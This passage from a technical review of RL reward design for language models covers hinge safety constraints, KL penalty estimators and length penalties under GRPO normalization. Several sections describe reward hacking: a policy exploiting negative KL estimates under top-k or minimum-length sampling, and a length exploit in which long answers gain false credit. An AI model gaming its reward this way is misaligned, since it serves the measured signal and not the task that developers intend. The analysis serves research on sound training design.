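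*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) provides a cleaner test of the hinge. Agents were trained to drive a simulated car to targets while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 25 per drive. The only difference between the two versions was whether the constraint applied to the mean cost or to each drive's excess over 25, which is the hinge. With the mean constraint, the average cost was 24.4, just inside the limit, but 36.4% of drives exceeded it. The hinge reduced that share to 9.4% and the average cost to 11.0, while the task reward fell only from 34.0 to 33.3.

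Costs in this task are never below zero, so safety compensation does not require a penalty that can be negative. A drive with a cost of 5 can offset one with a cost of 45, because they average to the limit of 25. As in the RePO results, the mean cost also fell below the limit, although the agent got no reward for going below it. The cost of a drive depends partly on luck, so an agent has to aim well below 25 to stay under it reliably.

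The hinge reduced the task reward more when the agents trained for a single limit instead of a range of limits. It then cut the share of drives over the limit from 32.6% to 0.7%, but the task reward fell from 36.8 to 30.1. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also allow a small average excess, so λ, unlike the weight in RePO, can fall again once the agent is safe enough.

### What later methods do with slack

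Several newer methods still limit an average and rely on the multiplier to handle any slack. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that take images as input, keeps the logarithmic rule. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the ordinary rule to GRPO, with a separate multiplier for each constraint.

*SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training robots, normalizes the reward and the cost separately before combining them with the multiplier. This keeps differences in scale from determining the trade-off, but it can also enlarge the hidden bonus. If the normalization divides by the standard deviation, as in standard GRPO, it magnifies tiny differences in cost between safe outcomes, as in the earlier toxicity example. Because the cost is normalized separately, this happens even when the task rewards differ, and the effect lasts until the multiplier reaches zero.

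*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model probably meets its limit. The guarantee applies to the expected cost, so safe answers to some prompts can still offset unsafe answers to others.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, remove the reward for slack with a fixed weight and a hinge on the average:

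J_r − λ max(0, J_c − d)

The penalty drops to zero as soon as the average meets the limit, without waiting for a multiplier to shrink. But the average is taken before the hinge is applied, so safe answers can still offset unsafe ones. In the example with two prompts, for any λ above 0.05, the best policy is the same as under the Lagrangian and gives the harmful answer every time. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety in expectation, not for each answer.

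Their costs run from 0 to 1, so a safe answer can offset only a limited amount of cost from unsafe ones. With a limit of 0.1 on the average cost, at most 20% of answers could have a cost of 0.5 or more. The signed scale in *Safe RLHF* gives no such bound.

Pandit and colleagues also object to ranking safe answers against each other, which they say can push a safe answer's cost above zero. They argue that the comparisons outweigh the labels, because a prompt with k answers yields k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels. This overstates the problem, because the loss in *Safe RLHF* includes two label terms for every comparison. Their examples are more convincing. For instance, the older cost model scored a reply as unsafe when it told a user not to attempt social engineering because it was dangerous and unethical.

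Human evaluators preferred the new method's answers in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The method changed both the cost model and the penalty, so these comparisons don't show which change helped.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. At every cost level, the share of answers above that level must be no larger than under a reference policy. The new policy therefore cannot offset additional answers at +5 with many answers at −10. But the protection depends on the reference policy. If 56% of the reference policy's answers were unsafe, as for the untrained Alpaca-7B, the constraint alone would allow the new policy the same share. The constraint also applies to costs below zero, so it can stop safe answers from becoming more direct if that would raise their costs above those of the reference.

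*Every Sample Counts* (2026) sets constraints on individual examples in ordinary fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. It reports the average slack and a measure of the worst 5% of cases. Costs of −10 and +5 have the same average as two costs of −2.5, so only the measure of the worst cases reveals that the answer with a cost of +5 is unsafe.

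## The KL penalty and its negative values

The KL penalty discourages departure from the reference model, so any reward it adds is for closeness to that model. Developers want some closeness, but they have to estimate it from sampled text. Single estimates are often negative, and subtracting a negative estimate adds reward. These additions are correct as long as the policy samples its own text without restrictions. If the text comes from a different sampling rule, a model can receive reward for closeness that it doesn't have.

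### What one token measures

The KL formula given earlier sums over every possible output, which is far too many to compute. But the sum weights each output by its probability under the policy, so it equals an average over text that the policy samples. In the implementation that Lambert describes, the policy writes an answer, both models compute the probability of each token in it, and the program subtracts the logarithms. For one token the estimate, called K1, is

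K1 = log(π(token) / π_ref(token)),

where both probabilities take the prompt and the preceding text into account. Adding K1 over all tokens gives the estimate for the answer.

Suppose the next word can only be "the" or "a". The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, and the policy now gives them 0.55 and 0.45. K1 is negative for "the", log(0.55/0.80) = −0.37, because the policy uses it less than the reference model does. It is positive for "a", log(0.45/0.20) = 0.81, because the policy uses it more. The true KL divergence is the average of these values weighted by the policy's probabilities, 0.55 × (−0.37) + 0.45 × 0.81 = 0.16.

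That average cannot be negative. For any positive number z, log z is at most z − 1. Setting z = π_ref/π and averaging over the policy's samples makes the right-hand side zero, because the reference probabilities sum to 1. The average of log(π_ref/π) is therefore at most zero, and since K1 is the negative of this log, its average is at least zero.

### Why the negative values belong in the reward

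Subtracting βK1 slightly rewards "the" and penalizes "a", so training moves probability from "a" to "the". Once the policy is back at 0.80 and 0.20, both values of K1 are zero and the penalty stops moving probability. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that K1 in the reward gives exactly the gradient of the KL divergence, and describes it as a restoring force.

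This bonus shrinks as the policy writes an answer more often, because K1 rises with the answer's probability. A toxicity classifier's score for a polite answer, by contrast, doesn't depend on how often the policy writes it. Training with a task reward settles where r − βK1 is equal for all answers, which is the KL-regularized optimum derived earlier.

Cutting K1 off at zero, as a hinge penalty would, removes part of this balance. Suppose "the" earns a task reward of 1, "a" earns 0, and β = 1. With ordinary K1, the policy settles at about 92% "the". "A" keeps the other 8% because its bonus grows as it becomes rarer. With K1 cut off at zero, "a" never gets a bonus and "the" always scores at least 0.78, so training pushes the probability of "a" toward zero.

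### When the sampler differs from the policy

All of this assumes that the tokens are sampled from the policy's own distribution. Suppose instead that the generating program always takes the most likely token. It then writes "the" every time, and the measured value is always −0.37, although the true divergence is still 0.16. At β = 0.1, subtracting this penalty adds about 0.037 to the reward for each token. If every position were like this one, a 200-token answer would gain 7.5, compared with a typical reward of 1 for being correct.

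A less extreme sampler can also produce a negative measurement. In this example, it does so if it picks "the" more than about 68% of the time, compared with the policy's own probability of 55%.

The false credit doesn't directly change the choice between "the" and "a". Every sample has the same K1 at that position, so subtracting the baseline removes it and the policy stays at 0.55. But answers differ in how many such positions they contain. A 200-token answer would earn about 3.7 more than a 100-token answer, which is enough to outweigh correctness. Training would then favor long answers and wording that leaves the policy less certain than the reference model about the next token.

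Splitting the KL divergence into two terms shows where the false credit comes from:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = entropy of π + average of log π_ref

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability, so the KL penalty rewards both variety and text that is likely under the reference model. Without the entropy term, the best policy in the example would always write "the", because the reference model gives it the highest probability.

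The program estimates entropy as the average of −log π over the sampled tokens. For the sampler that always writes "the", this estimate is 0.60, although the entropy of its output is actually zero. Adding the other term, log 0.80 = −0.22, gives the false credit of 0.37 that the policy receives in its reward.

### The warning in TRL and what its trainers do now

TRL is Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models. The *Training FAQ* in its 2024 documentation warned that some generation settings can make the measured KL divergence negative. It added that this may be much easier for a model to exploit than the actual task, and that the task reward can become small in comparison.

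One such setting is top-k sampling, which chooses only among the k most likely tokens. A policy can spread its probability so widely that each of these tokens is less likely than under the reference model. The sampler still picks one of them and never picks the unlikely tokens whose positive K1 would show that the policy has drifted.

The other is a minimum length, which makes the sampler ignore the end-of-text token until the answer is long enough. For K1 to be negative on the tokens that appear, the policy must give the end-of-text token a higher probability than the reference model does, leaving less for the others. The FAQ describes the reverse, a policy that gives this token a very low probability and all others very high ones, which would make K1 positive. Suppose the policy gives the ignored token a probability of 0.90 where the reference model gives it 0.01, and keeps the other tokens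 in proportion. Each token that appears then has K1 = log(0.10/0.99) = −2.29. With β = 0.1, 50 such tokens would add about 11.5 to the reward.

Hugging Face recommended switching off both settings, along with top-p sampling, which also excludes unlikely tokens. It gave this advice without an experiment, so we can't infer from it how often models learn the trick. In a forum post titled *Unstable PPO training*, one user reported a measured KL divergence of −5,529.82 and an automatic warning from TRL that this might precede failed training. The same log showed a probability ratio above two quadrillion, so something else may have been wrong with that run.

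The current trainers have safer defaults:

| TRL trainer | KL term by default | Default β |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None; if switched on, K3 in the loss | 0 |
| RLOO | K1 in the reward | 0.05 |
| PPO (experimental) | K1 in the reward, K3 available | 0.05 |

RLOO, a method related to GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. Hugging Face's trainers for both methods leave top-k and top-p sampling off and set no minimum length by default, according to *GRPO Trainer* and *RLOO Trainer*. When RLOO makes several updates from one batch, it measures the KL divergence of the earlier policy that generated the text, so the samples come from the policy being measured. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* logs the average of −log π over sampled tokens as a proxy for entropy.

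Even unrestricted sampling doesn't guarantee a match, because developers often generate text with a separate, faster program whose probabilities differ slightly from the training program's. When the GRPO trainer uses one such program, vLLM, it compares the probabilities that the two programs assign to each answer. By default, it discards any answer whose probability in the training program is more than three times its probability in vLLM. An optional setting, which follows *DeepSeek-V3.2*, applies a similar correction to the KL estimate.

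### An estimate that cannot go negative

K3 has the same average as K1 but is never below zero. With ρ = π_ref(token)/π(token),

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

The last part, −log ρ, is K1. The added part, ρ − 1, averages zero over the policy's own samples, so adding it doesn't change the expected value. K3 can't be negative, because log ρ is at most ρ − 1. K3 also varies less from sample to sample when the two distributions are close. In the first example it is 0.08 for "the" and 0.26 for "a", and the average is again 0.16. If the sampler always picked "the", the estimate would be 0.08, which is too low but still positive, so subtracting it can't raise the reward.

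This looks like a cure for negative KL. But an estimate can have the right average and still push the policy in the wrong direction. Take a policy that uses "the" too often, at 0.90 instead of 0.80:

| Token | Policy | Reference | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| "a" | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.69 | 0.31 |

To match the reference model, the policy should use "a" more. K1 is negative for "a", which indicates that the policy uses it too rarely, so subtracting K1 gives "a" a bonus. Subtracting K3 penalizes "a" much more than "the", because K3 measures the size of a discrepancy without its direction. Training then makes "a" even rarer, which raises K3 for "a" further and moves the policy away from the reference model.

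### Reward or loss

The effect of a KL estimate also depends on where developers put it. In the reward, the program treats the estimate as a fixed number that scales the update for the sampled answer. In the loss, the quantity that the optimizer tries to reduce, the program differentiates the estimate itself. For any estimate K, the correct gradient is the sum of both:

∇KL = average of ∇K + average of K × ∇log π

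Putting the penalty in the loss gives only the first part of the gradient, which comes from differentiating the estimator. Putting it in the reward gives only the second, which comes from the change in how likely the model is to produce each sample. For K1, the first part is the average of ∇log π, which is zero by the earlier proof about baselines. K1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while K1 in the loss only adds noise. For K3, neither part averages to zero in general, so either placement alone gives a biased gradient.

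Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the four placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. They used four values of β from 0.05 to 1 and also trained with no KL term. They made one update per batch so that the sampler matched the policy.

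| Placement | Average gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of β |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

A K1 term in the loss averages zero, but its noise can still destabilize training. It destabilized the Llama model at every β except 0.1, and when Shah and colleagues made four updates per batch, the Qwen runs collapsed at every β.

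The collapse with K3 in the reward shows that removing negative values does not always fix problems with a KL penalty. Shah and colleagues suggest that bias and high variance caused the collapse, and the example with "the" and "a" shows one way the bias can reinforce itself. They then put K3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient. In a shorter Qwen run with β = 0.1, this version trained well and scored about 59% on college biology questions, compared with 44% for K3 in the loss only. So the missing part of the gradient explains the collapse better than K3's values do. TRL's PPO trainer puts its KL estimate in the reward, so a user who selects K3 there gets the combination that collapsed.

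K3 in the loss gives a biased gradient, but it still moves the policy toward the reference model. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the gradient for a sampled token as (1 − ρ)∇log π. Averaged over the policy's samples, this is the gradient of the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which weights tokens by their probability under the reference model. The forward KL and the intended reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), are both zero when the models agree, but their gradients differ in strength elsewhere. If the policy uses a token 100 times as often as the reference model, the correct coefficient is log 100, or 4.6, while K3 in the loss gives 0.99. If the policy uses it a hundredth as often, the coefficients are −4.6 and −99. Liu and colleagues also criticize the penalty for being too weak on overused tokens and say it can become extremely large on neglected ones.

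Putting the KL estimate in the loss also prevents the length exploit described above. The estimate no longer enters an answer's advantage, so hundreds of negative values in a long answer can't add to its reward and make up for its being wrong.

K1 in the reward did better on every test than K3 in the loss, the other stable placement. With β = 0.05, the Qwen model solved 64.0% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 61.3% for K3 in the loss, and answered 64.7% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 52.5%. Llama gained more in mathematics, where it scored 48.1% compared with 41.9%, and its biology scores were almost equal. Shah and colleagues examined the models' entropy and forward KL divergence, but found that neither directly explained the difference.

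With K1 in the reward, rewarding closeness more strongly also lowered the Qwen model's score on the 500 problems, from 64.0% at β = 0.05 to 51.7% at β = 0.3 and 38.3% at β = 1.

An estimate can be non-negative and still give the right gradient. K2, which is half the square of K1, is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, but its gradient is K1 × ∇log π. Liu and colleagues prove that using K2 in the loss is therefore equivalent to using K1 in the reward when the policy samples its own text. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a variant, K3+, with the value of K3 and the gradient of K2. A developer who checks only whether an estimate is unbiased and non-negative would wrongly choose K3 over K2 for the loss.

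### Fixed, adjustable and absent penalties

In early RLHF work, developers chose a target for the KL divergence and let the program adjust β. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, gives the rule from the first such project on language models:

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e), where e = (measured KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2.

Runs with different random seeds then ended up at about the same distance from the reference model, which made them easier to compare. But the rule adjusts β using the measured KL divergence. If a restricted sampler keeps that measurement negative, e stays at −0.2 and β falls by 2% per update, to about 13% of its starting value after 100 updates. The smaller β reduces the false credit, but it also weakens the pull back toward the reference model while the true divergence may be growing.

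Lambert reports that developers have since returned to a small fixed β or dropped the term. TRL removed its adjustable version. *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, a documentation page for the training library verl, describes a choice between a KL penalty in the reward and one in the loss. The loss version is off by default, and switching it on turns the reward version off, so these settings don't allow K3 in both places.

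The team behind GLM-5, a language model trained for agent tasks, removed the KL term to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI trained its Kimi models from K2 to K3 without a KL penalty or a reference model. When Lambert and colleagues trained TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. Lambert attributes the general trend away from KL penalties to verifiable rewards, which are much harder to over-optimize than learned reward models and so leave less for the penalty to prevent.

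Removing the penalty can still destabilize training when the text comes from an outdated copy of the policy. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and a 4-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle, with a long delay between generating answers and learning from them. Runs without a KL term were unstable, but a penalty with β of only 0.005 kept training stable if it used K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, even though neither gives a correct gradient in this setting. Liu and colleagues point to ProRL, a method for long training runs that keeps the penalty, using K2 in the loss, and periodically replaces the reference model so that the policy isn't held near its starting point forever.

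For agents that use tools, Lambert considers drift from the sampler a bigger problem than drift from the original model. In TMax, instability grew in tasks with more than 10 turns and did not appear in those with fewer than 5. GLM-5 and the Kimi models were therefore trained without updates from any token whose probability differed too much between the generating program and the training program. Unlike a subtracted KL estimate, this limit adds nothing to the reward, so tokens within the allowed range get no bonus for a closer match.

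## Length penalties and comparison within a group

Correct answers to the same question usually differ in length, so a length penalty gives the shorter ones a higher reward. The developer usually intends some of this difference and uses λ to set its size. When GRPO compares several answers to one question, group normalization can override that setting.

### What the extra tokens contain

Reasoning models write far more than they need to when answering some questions. In *DRPO*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that models like DeepSeek-R1 use about 1,000 tokens to add 2 and 3, while an ordinary language model needs about 10.

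Much of the excess is repeated checking. In *APR*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that nearly 45% of the reasoning came after the sentence in which a model's final answer first appeared, across four models and six sets of mathematics problems. The checking rarely changed the answer. In one small model's solutions to MATH problems, the first complete answer matched the final one 95.78% of the time.

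A penalty on total length applies equally to this tail and to the reasoning that produced the answer. *APR* therefore penalizes only the tokens after the answer first appears, and only in correct solutions. Shortening the derivation then earns no direct reward, although a model could also reduce the measured tail by delaying its answer until the end.

### How a correct answer falls below the average

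Li and colleagues give an example with six answers to one question, three of them correct. The penalty lowers the reward of correct answers according to their length and leaves wrong answers at zero.

| Answer | Tokens | Reward before | Advantage before | Reward after | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,000 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 1.44 |
| Correct | 2,500 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
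| Correct | 4,000 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.20 | −0.17 |
| Three wrong | 2,800 to 3,800 | 0 | −0.91 | 0 | −0.77 |

The longest correct answer still earns more than a wrong one, but it earns less than the group's mean of 0.255, so training makes it less likely. (Li and colleagues put its advantage before the penalty at 1, which comes from dividing the squared deviations by six. Their −0.17 comes from dividing by five, as the table does throughout.)

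Even with a negative advantage, the long answer remains 0.61 above the wrong ones, so its odds against them improve. They fall only against shorter correct answers, which is roughly what a length penalty is for. However, solutions share reasoning steps, so making one correct solution less likely can also make its steps less likely on questions where the model has no shorter solution. Li and colleagues consider this the root cause of the accuracy loss from length penalties.

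The example also uses a very strong penalty, with λ = 1. Let p be the share of correct answers in the group and c̄ their average penalty. The group's mean reward is p(1 − λc̄), so correct answer i gets a negative advantage when

λ(c_i − p c̄) > 1 − p.

With half the answers correct, the long correct answer becomes a negative example only if λ exceeds about 0.90. If the penalties stayed the same, that threshold would be 0.34 with seven of eight answers correct and 0.18 with 15 of 16 correct. As the model gets better at a question, a weaker penalty can turn a correct answer into a negative example.

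Li and colleagues applied six published reward designs, at the settings their developers used, to an invented group of ten answers, eight of them correct. Each design gave at least one correct answer a negative advantage, and HAPO did so for six of the eight. Under ShorterBetter, a correct answer of 6,400 tokens received −3.2, while the two wrong answers received −0.1 and 0.

### When every answer is correct

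At p = 1 the right-hand side of the condition is zero, and any answer with an above-average penalty gets a negative advantage, however small λ is. Chang and colleagues show that the weight then cancels, as it did for the extra term that Gwak and Ritter added on purpose. If each reward is 1 − λL_i, where L_i is the penalized length, the advantage is

A_i ≈ −(L_i − L̄) / s_L.

L̄ is the average of the lengths in the group, and s_L is their standard deviation. Even at λ = 0.0002, two correct answers with penalized lengths of 1,000 and 1,001 tokens get advantages of about 0.70 and −0.70.

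Such groups are common late in training. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which all 16 answers were correct for nearly 40% of the questions in a batch.

An experiment by Li and colleagues supports the derivation, although they didn't design it as a test. They retrained models with ALP, a length penalty that grows with the share of correct answers, at weights of 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. The largest weight could subtract at most 0.0008 from the reward of an 8,000-token answer. They scored each model by its relative cut in length minus ten times its relative loss of accuracy, both compared with the same training without a penalty. The 7-billion-parameter model scored −0.13, −0.68 and −1.57, from the smallest weight to the largest. At the largest weight, it therefore lost at least 15% of its accuracy, unless its answers got longer.

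The weight did matter here, which the formula can also explain. At weights this small, the standard deviation of the rewards, λs_L, is no longer much larger than ε, the constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is one millionth, as it was for Gwak and Ritter, and the lengths have a standard deviation of 500 tokens, the push reaches 33%, 83% and 98% of full strength at the three weights. ALP also penalizes wrong answers for their length, so groups in which every attempt fails also push the model toward shorter answers.

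### Why the weight still matters

Chang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 250 steps at two penalty weights. With λ = 0.0002, its accuracy was 4.0% higher than with λ = 0.0005, and its answers shrank by 4.4% less. If the weight canceled everywhere, the two runs should have ended with about the same accuracy and answer length.

The difference could come from groups with both right and wrong answers, where the standard deviation depends mostly on correctness and λ no longer cancels. We can compare the advantages of three correct answers, with redundant tails of 400, 1,400 and 2,400 tokens, in a group that includes a wrong answer and in one that doesn't.

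| Answer | All correct, either weight | One wrong, λ = 0.0002 | One wrong, λ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail of 400 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.32 |
| Tail of 1,400 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Tail of 2,400 | −1.00 | −0.05 | −0.98 |
| Wrong | – | −1.37 | −0.52 |

At the higher weight, the correct answer with the longest tail ranks below the wrong one. The penalty for a tail exceeds the reward for being correct once the tail is longer than 1/λ tokens, which is 2,000 at the higher weight and 5,000 at the lower one. The average tail at the start was about 1,400 tokens, so the higher weight would have given many more correct answers a reward near or below zero. This fits the lower accuracy, but one comparison of two weights can't rule out chance.

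### Normalizing separately

One family of remedies changes what the program normalizes together. DRPO, the method that Li and colleagues propose, compares correct answers only with other correct answers. Each gets a positive weight,

w_i = exp(−L_i / (TC)) / (average of the same quantity over the correct answers),

where C is the maximum length and T sets how much length matters. A separate term pushes wrong answers down regardless of their length. With C = 8,000 and T = 0.1, the three correct answers in the first example get weights of 1.86, 0.99 and 0.15.

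This rule never makes a correct answer a negative example, but it still gives a bonus for shortness, so an answer with a weight of 0.15 can lose probability to one with 1.86. The formula also doesn't divide by the spread of the lengths, which may be the more valuable change. Correct answers of 1,000 and 1,001 tokens get weights of 1.0006 and 0.9994, so a trivial difference in length has a trivial effect, and T means the same thing in every group.

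In tests on four sets of mathematics problems, DRPO cut the 7-billion-parameter model's answers from 3,053 tokens to 1,502 and lowered performance by 2.6%, compared with the same method without a length term. RLOO with a length penalty cut them from 2,975 tokens to 1,841 and lowered performance by 7.1%. But DRPO replaces GRPO's whole objective, so the comparison doesn't show how much of DRPO's better result comes from keeping the signal positive.

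GDPO, by Liu and colleagues, normalizes each reward separately, adds the results and rescales the sums across the batch. This distinguishes combinations of rewards that GRPO would merge. But, as with separately normalized safety costs, it can magnify small differences, even in groups with both right and wrong answers. With a penalty on every token, in a group of two, a correct answer of 1,001 tokens would get 0.71 for correctness and −0.71 for length, and a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens would get the reverse. At equal weights both sums are zero, so the one-token difference in length would cancel the difference in correctness.

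Liu and colleagues avoid that case by using a length reward of 1 for any answer up to 4,000 tokens and 0 for longer ones. An answer of 500 tokens then earns no more than one of 3,900. The shape of the reward removes the bonus below the limit, and the separate normalization has no part in that. Rare violations still produce very large advantages. Take a group of 16 with eight correct answers, where only one answer exceeds the limit and it is correct. Its advantage, before GDPO's rescaling, depends on the method and on whether wrong answers can also earn the length reward:

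| Method | Any short answer earns the length reward | Only short, correct answers earn it |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.85 | 0.06 |
| GDPO | −2.78 | 0.11 |

Restricting the reward to correct answers keeps the long answer from becoming a negative example under either method. The restriction helped GDPO more than GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter version of R1 solved 55.4% of AIME problems before this training. With the unrestricted reward, it solved 50.2% after GRPO and 53.1% after GDPO. With the restricted reward, it solved 53.3% after GRPO and 57.7% after GDPO, and the share of GDPO's answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. GDPO did better than GRPO even with the unrestricted reward, so the benefit of its clearer signal apparently outweighed the harm from its harsher treatment of rare long answers.

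The restriction also made the weight on the length reward more useful, because the share of answers over the limit then rose steadily as the weight fell. Without the restriction, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed that share, and a clear effect appeared only at 0.25.

### A weight that can reach zero

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, calculate a new weight for every group. They first estimate the length at which the model is most likely to be right, treating the lengths of all answers and of correct answers as two bell curves. If m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation for all answers, and m₂ and s₂ those for correct ones, the best length is

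L* = (s₁² m₂ − s₂² m₁) / (s₁² − s₂²), provided s₁ > s₂.

A correct answer then gets the hinge penalty c_i = max(0, L_i − L*), and a wrong answer gets none. The weight is the largest one that keeps every correct answer's advantage at zero or above:

λ = (share of wrong answers) / (largest c − average c)

If every answer in a group is correct, λ is zero. This removes the bonus for shortness in the groups where GRPO would otherwise apply it at full strength. In any group, correct answers up to the estimated best length get no bonus for being shorter than one another.

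In mixed groups, the weight only limits the size of the bonus. In the first example, the correct lengths vary more than the lengths overall, and the formula has no peak. In that case, Hu and colleagues use the shortest answer as the target, which here is 2,000 tokens. The rewards become 1, 0.84 and 0.37, and the 4,000-token answer gets an advantage of exactly zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

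Always choosing the largest permitted weight also enlarges small differences. Suppose a group has two wrong answers and two correct ones, of 1,000 and 1,001 tokens, and the target is 1,000. The largest penalty is 1 and the average is 0.25, so λ = 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. The one extra token therefore reduces the reward for that correct answer by two thirds.

SmartThinker still gets good results. It cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average answer from 8,463 tokens to 5,382, while average accuracy on three sets of problems rose from 73.1% to 74.5%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 60.7% to 61.9%, but with a fixed weight it fell to 57.5%. The fixed weight also shortened answers more, to 3,644 tokens rather than 5,169. It may have been too strong, so the comparison doesn't establish that a weight has to adapt.

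### Leaving out uniform groups

A simpler way to stop the cancellation is to discard the groups in which it happens. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does this by updating the policy only on groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. In a group of n answers with a single wrong one, the standard deviation of the correctness rewards is 1/√n. Dividing by this standard deviation magnifies a small length term by √n, or about 2.8 for the groups of eight that Chang and colleagues used. In an all-correct group, the magnification has no such limit.

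The weight therefore keeps most of its meaning, but the bonus persists in mixed groups, as the table of redundant tails shows. Chang and colleagues found that DAPO shortened answers much faster than GRPO. With λ = 0.0005, GRPO needed 600 steps to make answers as short as DAPO did in 50. They attribute the speed to another part of DAPO, a gradual penalty for overlong answers, so the result is little evidence about the effect of discarding uniform groups.

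The *DLER* recipe also discards uniform groups. It subtracts each group's mean reward but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Because the batch contains many right and wrong answers, a difference of one token stays negligible even in a group where every answer is correct. In a comparison on AIME problems, changing only the divisor improved accuracy by about 3% over GRPO at roughly the same length.

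### Limits and tolerance bands

*DLER* uses truncation as its only length penalty. It stops each answer at 4,000 tokens and gives unfinished answers a reward of zero. Every correct answer within the limit gets a reward of 1, regardless of its length.

Answers can still settle well below the limit, as they did at about 2,000 tokens when Liu and colleagues kept uniform groups in the batch. They attribute this to easy questions that the model always answers correctly and briefly. But the answers in a uniform group have equal rewards and therefore zero advantage, so they should not push lengths in either direction. Part of the reason may be that lengths vary between attempts, so if a policy averaged close to 4,000 tokens, many of its answers would run past the cutoff. When Liu and colleagues discarded uniform groups, harder questions filled the batch, and answers grew longer again after an initial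 drop.

With the full recipe, the 7-billion-parameter model's average answer shrank from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, and accuracy rose slightly on all five sets of problems. Liu and colleagues also tried three more elaborate length penalties in the same recipe, which changed the balance between length and accuracy but gave no better combination of the two. They conclude that the optimization method matters more than the shape of the penalty. The arithmetic of cancellation gives one reason to expect this. Under GRPO, a penalty's slope has an effect its designer never chose, and the recipe removes that effect for every shape.

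Where a reference answer exists, developers can set a limit for each question. Kim, Min and Jung (2026), in *Read Before You Use*, train a model to answer questions about stored images and text, and subtract

½ min(1, max(0, L − 2G) / (2G)),

where L is the number of words in the answer and G the number in the reference. An answer can be twice as long as the reference at no cost. The penalty then rises in a straight line and stops at 0.5, when the answer is four times as long. Inside the band there is no bonus for shortness, and the cap ensures that even a very long correct answer earns at least 0.5.

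Neither feature prevents cancellation just outside the band. If the reference has 10 words and two fully correct answers have 20 and 21, their rewards differ by 0.025, and standard group normalization turns that difference into advantages of 0.71 and −0.71.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, penalize answers that are either shorter or longer than a set range. Their model imitates particular people in conversation, so a reply much shorter than the person's real one is also a fault. Penalizing both removes the general reward for brevity, but it requires a known right length, which a mathematics problem doesn't have. Both teams used such a range as one part of a larger method and did not report its separate effect.

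### When shorter reasoning costs accuracy

Accuracy falls most on hard problems. At DRPO's strongest setting, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to grade-school problems shrank from 1,563 tokens to 356, and accuracy fell by only 1.1%. On AIME problems, the same setting scored −0.73 on the measure that subtracts ten times the loss of accuracy, which implies that accuracy fell by at least 7%.

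Stronger models may also have less to gain. Liu and colleagues applied their recipe to an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model that was already better at mathematics. Its answers became 55% shorter, but its accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5% on AIME and rose slightly on three of the other four problem sets. They suspect that the public training problems were too easy for this model. When they added only the largest quarter of the changes from training to the original model, at reduced strength, the AIME score recovered and answers were still 46% shorter.

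Some reported gains depend on the test's token limit. Chang and colleagues stopped every test answer at 8,192 tokens. Under that limit, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 37.7% of the 2024 AIME problems, and the model trained with *APR* solved 44.0%. The original model solved 55.4% in the *DLER* tests, which allowed 32,000 tokens. Shortening answers clearly helps a model that would otherwise reach the limit before finishing. The correct result had already appeared in 23.2% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's unfinished answers.

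Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) offer the most systematic comparison of length penalties in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They trained three models with several penalties at many strengths, keeping other settings matched. Accuracy was often highest at an intermediate length. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 24.7% of the 2024 AIME problems with answers of about 6,600 tokens, but only 19.5% when it was trained without a penalty and wrote more than 12,000 tokens. The pattern was weaker for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which did at least as well without a penalty.

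Nohara and colleagues investigated why long answers did worse by sampling many answers to each problem and checking the most common one. Its accuracy kept improving with length, even where the accuracy of single answers had leveled off or fallen. Longer reasoning made the most common answer more reliable, but it also made more of the individual answers differ from it. A moderate length penalty can therefore improve accuracy when a user sees only one answer but reduce it when a system takes a majority vote.

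Short answers have a different advantage when a program can check the results, as with code that must pass tests. The 7-billion-parameter *DLER* model produced 256 answers to an AIME problem in about 85 seconds, less time than the original model needed for one. At least one of the 256 answers was correct for 83% of the problems.

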